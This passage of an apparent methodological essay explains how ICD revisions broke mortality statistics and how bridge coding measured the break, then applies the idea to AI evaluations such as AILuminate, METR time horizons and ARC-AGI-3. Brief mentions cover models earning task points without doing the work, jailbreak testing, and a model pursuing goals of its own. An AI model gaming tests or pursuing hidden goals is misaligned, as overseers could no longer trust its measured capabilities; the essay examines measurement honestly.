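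The timing of edits is more informative, though only over many revisions. If companies mostly revise their thresholds because they have learned something, the edits should be spread out, with some tightening the threshold and others loosening it. If they mostly revise to loosen the threshold, edits should cluster just before a model crosses it. Anthropic has reworded its threshold four times, which is too few to show a pattern.

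The autism record is more convincing because psychiatrists published their evidence and draft criteria before the change took effect. Lord's team had used patient data to show that clinics applied the old subtypes differently. McPartland's team tested the draft criteria and warned of a large drop in diagnoses a year before the manual came out. Critics and defenders could then debate how the criteria applied to the same patients.

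A comparable record for an AI threshold would start with a specific case that was misclassified under the old wording, preferably written down before the company knew how its next model would perform. The company would publish the new wording as a draft and give outsiders enough of its test evidence to apply both versions. It would also state which safeguards the old wording would have required and whether they remain in place, as it would when dropping a category.

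Anthropic's July edit meets part of this standard. The company described the case that caused the problem, and anyone can check its reasoning without seeing test results. The explanation would be stronger if the company had also disclosed whether any current model was near the threshold under the April wording.

The removal of the junior-researcher condition in February is harder to defend on the published record. Anthropic had admitted two weeks earlier that this condition was getting hard to rule out, yet its announcement of the new policy did not explain why a model that can replace a junior researcher no longer needed its own threshold. One possible reason is that the old condition existed largely to make the company examine whether such a model might pursue goals of its own, and the separate sabotage threshold now covers much of that. Anthropic had also begun publishing sabotage risk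 reports on its strongest models before the rewrite. If it had explained this next to the deleted text, readers could have judged whether the new threshold covers every model that the old one would have caught.

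## Measuring the break by classifying the same cases twice

Published totals alone could not show how much the new definition of autism had changed the figures. Mortality statisticians avoid this problem by classifying the same deaths under both the old and new editions of the classification, a method called bridge coding. Because the deaths are the same, any difference in the results must come from the classification and the way coders applied it.

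American statisticians have published such studies since at least the fifth edition of the ICD. The United States switched from the ninth edition to the tenth for deaths from 1999 onward, and the study of that change eventually covered almost every death in the country in a single year.

### Recoding the deaths of 1996

Anderson and colleagues took the deaths of US residents in 1996, which already had codes from the ninth edition, and classified them again under the tenth. By their preliminary report in 2001, they had coded 1,852,671 of the 2,314,690 deaths, or 80 percent, under both editions.

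Software did nearly all of this work, in two steps. One program coded each condition on a certificate, and another applied the ICD's rules to choose the underlying cause. The team ran the stored 1996 records through new versions of both programs, written for the tenth edition.

The software rejected about a fifth of the records. Some contained wording it did not recognize, and others mentioned causes that needed a careful human reader or that nobody had programmed, such as deaths in childbirth, complications of surgery and adverse effects of drugs. More than 450,000 certificates needed hand coding, and coders had finished 13,703 of them by the time of the report.

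The team also removed about 40,000 records because the cause of death had changed after the first filing. A violent death may reach the statistics office marked "pending investigation" and be reclassified as a suicide or homicide months later. The office had corrected the old code for these records but not the stored text, so the study would have compared a final cause of death with a provisional one.

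The sample was therefore huge but not random. The team argued that this mattered little for most causes, because a bridge study can work with the wrong mix of heart disease and cancer as long as the heart disease deaths in the sample move between categories about as often as those outside it. For causes where this was doubtful, or where the file contained fewer than 20 deaths, the report generally prints an asterisk instead of a result.

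### The comparability ratio

The main result for each cause is its comparability ratio:

C = deaths assigned to the cause under the new version / deaths assigned to it under the old version

The sample had 1,346 deaths classified as viral hepatitis under the ninth edition and 1,123 under the tenth, a drop of about 17 percent, so C is 1,123 / 1,346, or 0.8343. Deaths classified as septicemia, or blood poisoning, rose from 17,791 to 21,258, an increase of almost 20 percent and a ratio of 1.1949.

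Both counts have to use the same headings. The old American summary tables listed 72 causes and grouped accidents with the adverse effects of medical treatment, while the new ones listed 113 and separated the two. If the statisticians had divided the new accident count by the old one, the ratio would have been lower partly because the new heading covered less. They avoided this by matching ninth-edition codes to the 113 new headings, though such code-to-code tables also have problems.

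Coders later worked through most of the cases, and CDC's *Comparability ratio*, a web page updated in September 2026, lists the final ratios. The counts below come from the preliminary sample.

| Cause | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Preliminary ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 | 0.6974 |
| Heart disease | 624,405 | 615,564 | 0.9858 | 0.9852 |
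| Cancer | 461,544 | 464,688 | 1.0068 | 1.0093 |
| Stroke and related diseases | 129,640 | 137,264 | 1.0588 | 1.0502 |
| HIV disease | 23,586 | 25,089 | 1.0637 | 1.0821 |
| Kidney disease (nephritis and related) | 20,242 | 24,939 | 1.2320 | 1.2555 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 | 1.5812 |

The preliminary ratios for these causes held up well, but the one for viral hepatitis did not. Richardson (2006), in *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10*, tabulated the nearly complete file of 2,296,922 double-coded deaths. The count of viral hepatitis deaths in that file falls from 3,769 to 2,693, a ratio of 0.71. The preliminary report had given a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.86.

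The preliminary sample had contained only about a third of the hepatitis deaths. Among the rest, the count fell by 35 percent. A confidence interval allows for chance, but not for possible differences between the certificates a computer can process and the ones it can't.

### Why pneumonia fell by 30 percent

The number of deaths assigned to pneumonia fell by almost a third because a rule for choosing the underlying cause had changed. No change to the definition of pneumonia would explain the drop. Influenza, in the same group, went only from 567 deaths to 572.

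Under Rule 3, a coder checks whether the provisionally chosen cause of death is obviously a direct consequence of another condition in Part 1 or Part 2 of the certificate, and if so, chooses that condition instead. Both editions have the rule, but the tenth treats pneumonia as a consequence of a much wider range of conditions.

Suppose a woman has a stroke and later dies of pneumonia, and her doctor writes "pneumonia" in Part 1 of the death certificate and mentions the stroke only in Part 2. A coder using the ninth edition could count this as a pneumonia death, but a coder using the tenth would count it as a stroke death, because people often get pneumonia after a stroke. This change moved deaths from pneumonia to heart disease, stroke, cancer, chronic lung disease, septicemia and several other causes.

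The effect on the national figures was dramatic. The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and, in preliminary figures, 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 31 percent in one year. To remove the effect of the new edition, a statistician multiplies the old count by the ratio:

91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144

This is roughly how many deaths the tenth edition would have assigned to influenza and pneumonia in 1998. By that estimate, deaths really fell by 458, or 0.7 percent. The age-adjusted death rate, which allows for changes in the population's ages, fell by 2.9 percent rather than the 32.1 percent in the raw figures.

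State health departments passed the method on to their own users. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* tells readers to multiply the state's 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 by 1.19, which gives 377, before comparing the total with the 1999 count.

The new edition also changed the ranking of the leading causes of death. When Anderson's team ranked the causes of death for 1996 under both the ninth and tenth editions, diabetes overtook influenza and pneumonia for sixth place, and Alzheimer's disease rose from outside the top ten to eighth. Chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten even though the tenth edition assigned it slightly more deaths.

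### Movements that cancel out

A category can have a ratio near 1 even when many deaths moved into and out of it. The ratio for cancer, 1.0068, reflects a net gain of 3,144 deaths, but many more than that moved. Some came in from pneumonia because of Rule 3. Others moved to HIV disease because coders using the tenth edition accept that HIV can lead to any cancer, while those using the ninth accepted this for only a few kinds. Others left because the ninth edition had sometimes told coders to read "mass" as a malignant tumor.

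Malnutrition is a more extreme case. In the full file, its count rose from 3,507 to 3,535 deaths, a ratio of 1.01. But 1,015 deaths had moved out of the category and 1,043 others had moved in, so almost three in ten of the deaths in it were different. The PTSD screening of American soldiers produced the same pattern.

A small percentage change can also involve many deaths. Heart disease, with a ratio of 0.9858, lost only 1.4 percent of its deaths, but that was 8,841 people in the sample, nearly twice as many as died of asthma. Most of the deaths moved out of the category had been coded as cardiac arrest under the old edition. Because the heart stops in every death, the tenth edition treats cardiac arrest as too vague to be an underlying cause if the certificate names anything more specific.

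To see these movements, statisticians need a table with the old categories as rows and the new ones as columns. The invented example below has 350 deaths, which move in the same directions as the real ones did.

| | New: pneumonia | New: cancer | New: HIV | Old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: pneumonia | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Old: cancer | 0 | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Old: HIV | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
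| New total | 70 | 200 | 80 | 350 |

The ratios are 0.70 for pneumonia, 1.00 for cancer and 1.60 for HIV. They are calculated only from the totals at the edges of the table. The middle of the table shows that 20 of the 30 deaths added to HIV came from cancer, although cancer's total stayed the same. From the totals alone, all 30 would seem to have come from pneumonia. A ratio is enough to adjust a national total, but a researcher following particular patients or a committee that wants to know which rule caused a change needs the whole table.

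### Where the ratios fail

Each ratio is based on one year's deaths and can go out of date quickly. The ninth edition classified "Alzheimer's-type dementia" separately, as presenile dementia, because the wording wasn't a definite diagnosis. The tenth edition counts any mention of Alzheimer's as Alzheimer's disease. Doctors were increasingly using the vaguer wording, and presenile dementia deaths rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998.

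Anderson's team estimated what this did to the ratio by adding the two old categories together. For 1998 that gives (22,725 + 15,672) / 22,725, or 1.69, compared with 1.55 for 1996, and they thought it might reach 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. A statistician who applied the 1996 ratio to the 1998 count would get about 35,300 deaths instead of 38,400. Deaths would then falsely appear to jump by about 9 percent with the switch to the tenth edition.

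Ratios can also differ between groups. The rules are nearly the same for everyone, but a category can contain different illnesses in different groups, and the new edition may move only some of them. The ratio for septicemia was 1.19 across all ages and 1.38 for infants. CDC therefore warns against applying the national ratios to figures for one age group, race or sex. Anderson's team gave the same warning about individual states, so Wisconsin's adjusted figure of 377 is an approximation.

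A category with no earlier counterpart has no ratio. Under the tenth edition, 119 of the 1996 deaths fell into a new category for unspecified acute infections of the lower airways. The ninth had no matching codes, so calculating a ratio would require dividing by zero. In the reverse case, 144 infant deaths in the sample were classified as infectious diarrhea under the ninth edition and none were under the tenth. That gives a ratio of zero, which would erase the earlier deaths from any adjusted series.

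Finally, a ratio reflects any mistakes in the software as well as the changes in the new edition. Some of the fall in viral hepatitis came from faulty decision tables, which sent deaths to a category for the after-effects of hepatitis. The team found similar errors for tuberculosis and infections in newborns. These ratios were right for the first figures published under the tenth edition, which contained the same errors, but not for the corrected figures.

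The study also served as a trial run of the new rules. At first, the count of motor vehicle deaths fell by 15 percent because the tenth edition required the death certificate to say that the vehicle had a motor. American officials then decided that an accident on a highway or road could count as a motor vehicle accident even if the certificate didn't mention a motor. This raised the ratio from 0.85 to 0.98, and the change was in place for the preliminary 1999 figures.

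### False differences between groups

Richardson showed that a revision can distort a comparison between two groups even though both groups live through it. He was concerned with studies of workers, which often follow people for decades and compare those exposed to some hazard with those who were not. These studies produce a relative risk, which is the risk of dying from a certain cause in the exposed group divided by the risk in the other group.

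Suppose a factory stopped using a chemical in the 1970s. The exposed workers are older, so more of them died before 1999 and have codes from the ninth edition. If that edition was less likely to record their cause of death, the chemical will look safer than it is.

Richardson calculated the ratio of two relative risks: the one a study would find using the edition in force at each death, and the one it would find if every death had a tenth-edition code. The ratio depends mostly on sensitivity, the share of a cause's tenth-edition deaths that were also assigned to that cause under the ninth edition. For renal failure, that share was 21,255 of 29,487 deaths, or 72 percent. The error is largest when all the deaths in one group have ninth-edition codes and all those in the other have tenth-edition codes. The relative risk is then off by a factor of about 0.72 or 1.39, depending on which group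 has the ninth-edition codes.

| Cause | Range of the error factor | What a true relative risk of 2 could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.98 to 1.00 | 1.96 to 2.00 |
| Essential hypertension | 0.82 to 1.22 | 1.64 to 2.44 |
| Renal failure | 0.72 to 1.39 | 1.44 to 2.78 |

Few real studies would come near these extremes. If 80 percent of deaths among exposed workers and 20 percent of deaths in the comparison group were coded under the old revision, a true relative risk of 2 for renal failure would appear as about 1.6. That is still a serious error, but researchers can ignore the problem for lung cancer and most other cancers.

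For the badly affected causes, Richardson recommended recoding every death under one edition. This is hard for American researchers, who often get their data from a national death index that supplies the codes but not the certificates. They would have to collect the certificates and pay a trained coder to read them. They could instead analyze the years before and after the switch separately, but then they could not easily tell a coding effect from a real change in the hazard.

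### Two hospitals, two different breaks

American hospitals kept using a version of the ninth edition until October 2015. Before the switch, some had their coders classify the same patients under both editions, to train the coders and predict the effect on the hospital's income. *Exploring the implications of the new ICD-10-CM classification system for injury surveillance*, by Poltavskiy, Fenton and colleagues, uses such records from two large trauma centers, with 632 usable injury cases from one in California and 520 from one in the Midwest.

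Both hospitals moved between the same two editions, but their results were quite different. For causes of injury with at least 20 cases, the ratios ran from 0.85 to 1.9 in California and from 0.97 to 1.07 in the Midwest. In California, 13 percent of the injuries that the old system counted as motor vehicle traffic accidents moved to a new category for vehicle accidents away from traffic, compared with 1.4 percent in the Midwest.

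This is more surprising given how the hospitals did the coding. In California, the same person usually assigned both codes while reading the record once. In the Midwest, different people usually assigned them, and the second could not see the first one's code. Ordinary disagreement between coders should therefore have made the Midwestern results less consistent. Poltavskiy and colleagues suggest that some of the Californian coders had become more attentive to the difference between traffic and other accidents while preparing for the new edition. If so, training caused part of the apparent effect of the revision. One advantage of using software for both editions is that it avoids this problem, since a human coder who learns the new rules may also apply the old ones differently.

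They also measured agreement, by dividing the number of cases that both editions put in a category by the number that at least one edition put there. Several categories had a ratio of exactly 1 but agreement below 100 percent, so both editions put the same number of patients in them, but not all the same patients. Other cases moved because the new edition was more precise. The old edition had a single code for slipping, tripping or stumbling and counted all of these as falls, even when the patient stayed upright. The new edition has separate codes for slipping without falling, and the official tables count those injuries as overexertion.

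Without double-coded records, researchers have to estimate the break from the trend. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* did this for young adults in 12 states by fitting a line to the months before October 2015 and measuring the jump at the switch. For example, recorded hospital stays for traumatic brain injury rose significantly. This method takes little work and covers far more patients than a study of two hospitals can. But the jump also includes the effects of anything else that changed that month, and the method can't show which records changed category or where they went.

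### What bridge coding requires

The 1996 study was possible because the statistics office had kept the conditions on each certificate as well as the final code. Rule 3 depends on what else the doctor wrote, so it could not have been tested on a file containing only "pneumonia" for each death. For an AI test, the equivalent would be to store the model's full answers as well as its scores. Miniño and Anderson, in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, report that 21,290 deaths, or 0.9 percent, never got a tenth-edition code, partly because the office had lost the input files. They flagged these deaths and left them in the public file so that users could check whether they differed from the rest.

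Someone also has to keep the old rules usable. The 1996 deaths already had their old codes, so they only had to be coded under the new rules. To update the Alzheimer's ratio for 2005, however, statisticians would have had to run that year's certificates through the ninth-edition software as well. An office that deletes its old software when it switches cannot measure the break again with newer cases.

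Countries now moving to ICD-11 face the same choice. The Pan American Health Organization's *Transition to ICD-11* describes two parallel tracks, one to build the new edition into working health systems and one to code cases in both editions so that figures stay comparable with ICD-10. The break could be large. *Transitioning health data systems from International Classification of Diseases 10* (Harb, Sinno and colleagues, 2026) found that Lebanon's ratio of noncommunicable to communicable disease was 3.4 with ICD-10 and 2.3 with ICD-11. Without a bridge study, a health minister who saw those ratios in successive years might well mistake the change of edition for an epidemic.

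Classifying the same cases twice costs money, and it is easy to leave out of the budget because the new edition will work without it. Bringing the tenth edition into use for American deaths took a team of epidemiologists, statisticians, programmers and coding specialists more than seven years. Eight other federal bodies, including the National Cancer Institute and the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, helped pay for the double-coded file. An office planning to do the same should set the money aside before the switch, while its staff still use the old rules every day.

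## Keeping AI evaluation scores comparable when tests change

When statisticians recoded the deaths of 1996, they changed only the edition of the ICD. People who revise an AI evaluation often change several things at once. One advantage they have over medicine is that anyone who has saved a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the same model on a new test years later, and having taken the old test won't affect its results.

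At least six parts of an evaluation can move a score while the model stays the same.

| Part | Example of a change | Effect on an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories | The test makers add a hazard that the model handles badly | Its overall failure rate rises |
| Test items | Hard questions replace easy ones | Its score falls |
| Judge model | A new judge flags more harmless answers as harmful | Its failure rate rises |
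| Test setup | The model may keep its notes between steps | Its score rises |
| Reference systems | The models it is compared with improve | Its grade falls |
| Grading scale | The cut-off for "Good" moves | Its grade changes, but its percentage does not |

A new grading scale is the easiest of these changes to undo, because anyone who has the percentages can apply the old cut-offs to them. New questions are much harder to deal with because someone has to run the old model again.

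### AILuminate from v0.5 to v1.1

MLCommons changed nearly all of these parts between the first two releases of its safety benchmark.

| | v0.5 (April 2024) | v1.0 (December 2024) | v1.1 (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories | 13, seven of them with tests | 12, all with tests | The same 12 |
| Prompts | 43,090, built from templates | 12,000 secret and 12,000 for practice, in English | French added |
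| Judge | One safety classifier | A group of models | A group of models |
| Grades | High risk to low risk | Poor to Excellent | Poor to Excellent |

The one category that disappeared, elections, became part of "specialized advice" along with financial, health and legal questions. That merger can't have moved any scores, because v0.5 had no tests for either category. The bigger change was that five categories, including privacy and defamation, got their first tests, so an overall result from v1.0 covers hazards that v0.5 listed but didn't test.

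The prompts changed too. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that MLCommons hired three suppliers to write the v1.0 prompts and required the prompts to be novel. Developers are less likely to have already trained a model on novel prompts, but the two versions presumably have no prompts in common that could be used to compare them.

The grades also depend on other companies' models. MLCommons takes the percentage of a system's answers that break its rules and divides it by the percentage for a reference system. The reference system is the worse of the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. A ratio below 0.5 earns a Very Good, a ratio from 0.5 up to 1.5 a Good, a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 a Fair, and anything higher a Poor. Only Excellent has a fixed standard, which requires that at most 0.1 percent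 of answers break the rules.

A system that never changes can therefore slide down the scale:

| Year | System's violations | Reference's violations | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1 | Good |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 2 | Fair |
| 3 | 2% | 0.5% | 4 | Poor |

MLCommons intends the standard to rise for everybody as the reference improves, which Ghosh and colleagues expect to happen. A rising standard suits a buyer who wants to compare a chatbot with others available this year, but a regulator who wants to know whether chatbots are getting safer needs the percentages.

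The choice of judge can also change those percentages. Ghosh and colleagues designed the v1.0 judge to miss as few harmful answers as possible, and accepted that it would raise many false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of a system's answers are harmful. A judge that misses a tenth of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless answers will produce a violation rate of 2.9 percent (0.9 plus 1.98). A second judge that misses a fifth of the harmful answers but wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of the rest will produce a rate of 1.3 percent, less than half the first judge's rate for the same answers.

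Ghosh and colleagues point out that the same judge scores the reference system, so much of the bias cancels out of the grade. This works for systems that resemble the reference, but less well for others. If the reference gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time and another system does so 3 percent of the time, the true ratio is 3 and the system should get a Poor. The first judge would report 2.9 and 4.6 percent, a ratio of 1.6, and the system would get a Fair. No system could get an Excellent from that judge, since even a perfect one would appear to give harmful answers 2 percent of the time.

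MLCommons doesn't appear to have published scores for any model under both v0.5 and v1.0. This gap matters little, because *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* told readers not to use that version to assess safety. Later changes have been smaller. The February 2025 release added French, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), and AI Alliance's *MLCommons AILuminate* lists the same twelve categories as before. Even so, French and English grades can't be assumed to be equivalent, because MLCommons let its suppliers combine machine translation with human revision, and a judge may be better at spotting a harmful answer in one language than in the other.

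The nearest thing to bridge coding is a newer test, which MLCommons calls the AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark. It keeps the hazard categories, the judge and the grading logic, and compares each system's ordinary results with its results when prompts try to trick it into breaking the rules. Because so little else changes, the difference is mostly due to the attacks. (Its draft release is also numbered v0.5, which invites confusion with the 2024 trial version.)

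MLCommons could do the same for its next revision, because its software already keeps a journal of every run and all its outcomes. Ghosh and colleagues mention a possible improvement that would need such a comparison. At present, if a prompt about defamation draws out advice on committing fraud, the violation counts under defamation. A future version might count it under the hazard in the answer, which would move violations between categories just as Rule 3 moved deaths from pneumonia to stroke. MLCommons could apply both rules to the answers in its journal and publish the resulting table before it switched.

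### METR's time horizons on two sets of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has scored the same models under two versions of its tests. Its main measure is the 50 percent time horizon. If a model has a time horizon of one hour, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert an hour.

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced version 1.0 of the measure with version 1.1. The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR removed or modified tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors, or a model could easily earn the points without doing the work.

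It then estimated the time horizons of 14 models again. The table gives some of them in minutes.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but those for the oldest models went down and those for the newest went up, which made the trend line steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time for time horizons fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the estimated growth rate from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold, based on largely the same models.

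According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the most relevant news in the update was that METR's estimates of AI progress had "gotten a lot faster". The estimates did get faster, and the new ones may well be better. But changing the tasks did not speed up AI progress itself, and a reader who compared last year's published rate with this year's could easily think that progress had sped up.

METR reported both trends and explained that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It also warned against being too reassured by the overlapping margins of error. Those margins allow for the difference that a completely new set of tasks might make, but the two versions share many tasks, so a gap of this size is more meaningful than the overlap suggests.

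The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 barely changed, at about 196 days in both versions. The figures agree partly because both trend lines use the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR had not run on the new tasks.

At the same time, METR switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran three models in all four combinations. The results, again in minutes, show why this was useful.

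| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new software appears to lower o3's score by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raise it by 3 minutes on the new ones. If METR had tried the software only on the old tasks, it might have applied a correction that the new ones did not need. Some of these differences are noise, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old tasks with the old software. It concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the overall change.

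METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, keeps both versions available, so anyone drawing a trend can use one version throughout.

### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. A model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent or 70.3 percent in November 2026, depending on the test setup.

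The difference is in what the model retains between moves. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and summarizes the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly, and OpenAI noticed that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

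ARC Prize, which runs the test, initially defended using one setup for everybody, saying that official scores avoid company-specific settings so that comparisons are fair, The Decoder reported. It was disputed whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked these features, which would have made the common setup not quite neutral.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting scores for both the standard setup and the adapted one. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. According to ARC Prize, the standard score shows how models compare under identical minimal conditions, while the adapted score shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

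Scores on both setups exist for at least four models. The last column is calculated like a comparability ratio.

| Model | Standard | Adapted | Adapted divided by standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 1.2 |

No single ratio converts one kind of score into the other, just as the two American trauma hospitals had no common ratio. The order changes as well. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and loses to it on the adapted one. (Its 97.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and presumably reflects an adapted setup, since Faisal gives 81.2 percent for the standard one.)

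That results table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists GPT-5.6's July score of 7.78 percent on the standard setup and GPT-6's September score of 99.95 percent on the adapted one. The column therefore shows a rise of 92 points in two months. Scores on the standard setup rose by 55 points, which is still a large improvement, but about two fifths of the apparent gain came from the change in setup.

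Even within one setup, scores can depend heavily on how much reasoning is allowed. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort. Under the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, and oddly the lowest came from the "low" level rather than from no reasoning. Under the adapted setup, every score was above 96 percent. Those scores are too close together to rank models, though the test still separates models under the standard setup.

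For a capability threshold, the adapted score is usually the better guide. Someone who wants to misuse a model will give it whatever memory and tools help most, so testers who leave those out may wrongly conclude that the model is safely below the threshold. The standard setup is more useful for measuring change from year to year because it can stay the same. A company that can run only one should choose the strongest realistic setup for its safety decision and record enough detail to repeat the test.

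### Putting different tests on one scale

School examiners have long compared students who took different versions of a test by keeping some questions, called anchor items, the same in both versions. If this year's students do better than last year's on the anchor items but worse on the whole test, the other questions probably got harder.

Item response theory turns this idea into a calculation. In a common version, the chance that someone answers a question correctly is:

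P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. Statisticians estimate all these numbers together by finding the values that best fit the answers. Ability and difficulty share a scale whose zero point is arbitrary, so someone has to set it.

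Suppose Model A took version 1 of a test and Model B took version 2. The same anchor items make up half of each version. To keep the arithmetic simple, a is 1 for every question and the anchor items all have a difficulty of 0.

| | Anchor items | Other questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A on version 1 | 50% | 73% | 62% |
| Model B on version 2 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| Model A on version 2 (predicted) | 50% | 12% | 31% |

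Model B is the stronger model, even though it scored 50 percent on version 2 and Model A scored 62 percent on version 1. Their results on the anchor items give Model A an ability of 0 and Model B an ability of 1. It follows that the other questions in version 1 have a difficulty of −1, and those in version 2 a difficulty of 2. The formula then predicts that Model A would have got only 12 percent of the hard questions right, and 31 percent of version 2 as a whole, so the two models can be compared without running Model A again.

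METR's time horizon uses much the same curve. METR fits a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a task takes people, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. Human time replaces b, and the model's time horizon replaces θ. The scale is therefore in units of time, which still mean something when the tasks change, unlike an ordinary percentage.

However, the unit is only as accurate as the human times. METR had measured them for 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the rest. It also revised the human time for 26 existing tasks, and that alone can change a model's estimate. If METR decides that a task takes people four hours instead of two, every model that solved it looks more capable.

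*How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, is right that a few successes on long tasks can strongly affect a model's estimate. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate in version 1.1 is 320 minutes, with an error range of 170 to 729 minutes. The post also argues that the curve itself produces much of the smooth upward trend, and that a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the line. This is overstated, because the line would flatten if new models stopped solving longer tasks.

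Anchor items could also help with the models METR did not retest. If all 53 updated tasks were among those it kept, 102 tasks are identical in both versions. METR could use the old results on those tasks to place these models roughly on the new scale. Another 13 tasks changed only in their estimated human time, so the old results on them remain usable too.

Different tests often have no questions in common, but they can still be linked if some of the same models have taken both. Epoch AI, a research group, uses this overlap in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. The formula is essentially the one above, with a whole benchmark in place of a question. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and each model gets a single capability score. If a group of models has taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the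 new one is. Other models then need to take only one of the two to be compared. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 150.

The index depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that one number can describe a model's ability well enough, although a model may be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at using a web browser. The second is that a benchmark's difficulty stays the same over time, which it won't if the answers leak. The third is that test setups are similar. ARC-AGI-3, for example, would look much easier or harder depending on which column of scores somebody entered.

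The assumption of a single ability is the most worrying one for risk categories. A model could be unremarkable overall and still give unusually good help with a biological weapon, and a general index would hide this by averaging. A regulator would do better to build a separate scale for each hazard. That would require more questions and more models per category than most safety tests have, and a scale of ability may not make sense for refusing harmful requests.

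### When questions leak

SWE-bench Verified was for a while one of the most quoted tests of AI coding. OpenAI released it in 2024 with 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, all screened by human programmers. For each problem, the model has to change the project's code so that it passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recorded that September. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

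These two faults make high scores hard to interpret. If the tests wrongly reject good solutions to a tenth of the problems, a model that hasn't memorized solutions can't score much above 90 percent. A model that scores 95 may have memorized the specific solutions the tests accept. The last few points therefore no longer measure what they did in 2024, even though the label and scale are the same.

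Leaks of anchor items are especially harmful. In the earlier example, suppose Model B had seen the anchor items in training and got 88 percent of them right. The formula would put its ability at 2 instead of 1. It would also overestimate the difficulty of the other questions in version 2, so every later model that took them would get too high a score.

Keeping test questions secret helps a lot. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on unpublished puzzle sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). MLCommons keeps its official prompts confidential and has others in reserve. It drew the official and practice prompts at random from the same pool, so a system that does much better on the practice set has probably been tuned to it. MLCommons doesn't give the companies its prompts or its judge in advance, as Business Wire noted when v1.1 came out.

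An anchor item has to stay secret for longer than an ordinary question, though, because it is useful only if testers keep reusing it. Each time they test a model on a company's own servers, the company receives the question. To keep the test private, the company has to promise not to store or train on what it receives, and outsiders can't easily check that it complies. A practical compromise is to replace the anchor items gradually, so that each version of the test shares some with the one before, and to drop any that new models suddenly answer correctly much more often than other questions of the same difficulty.

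### When old models disappear

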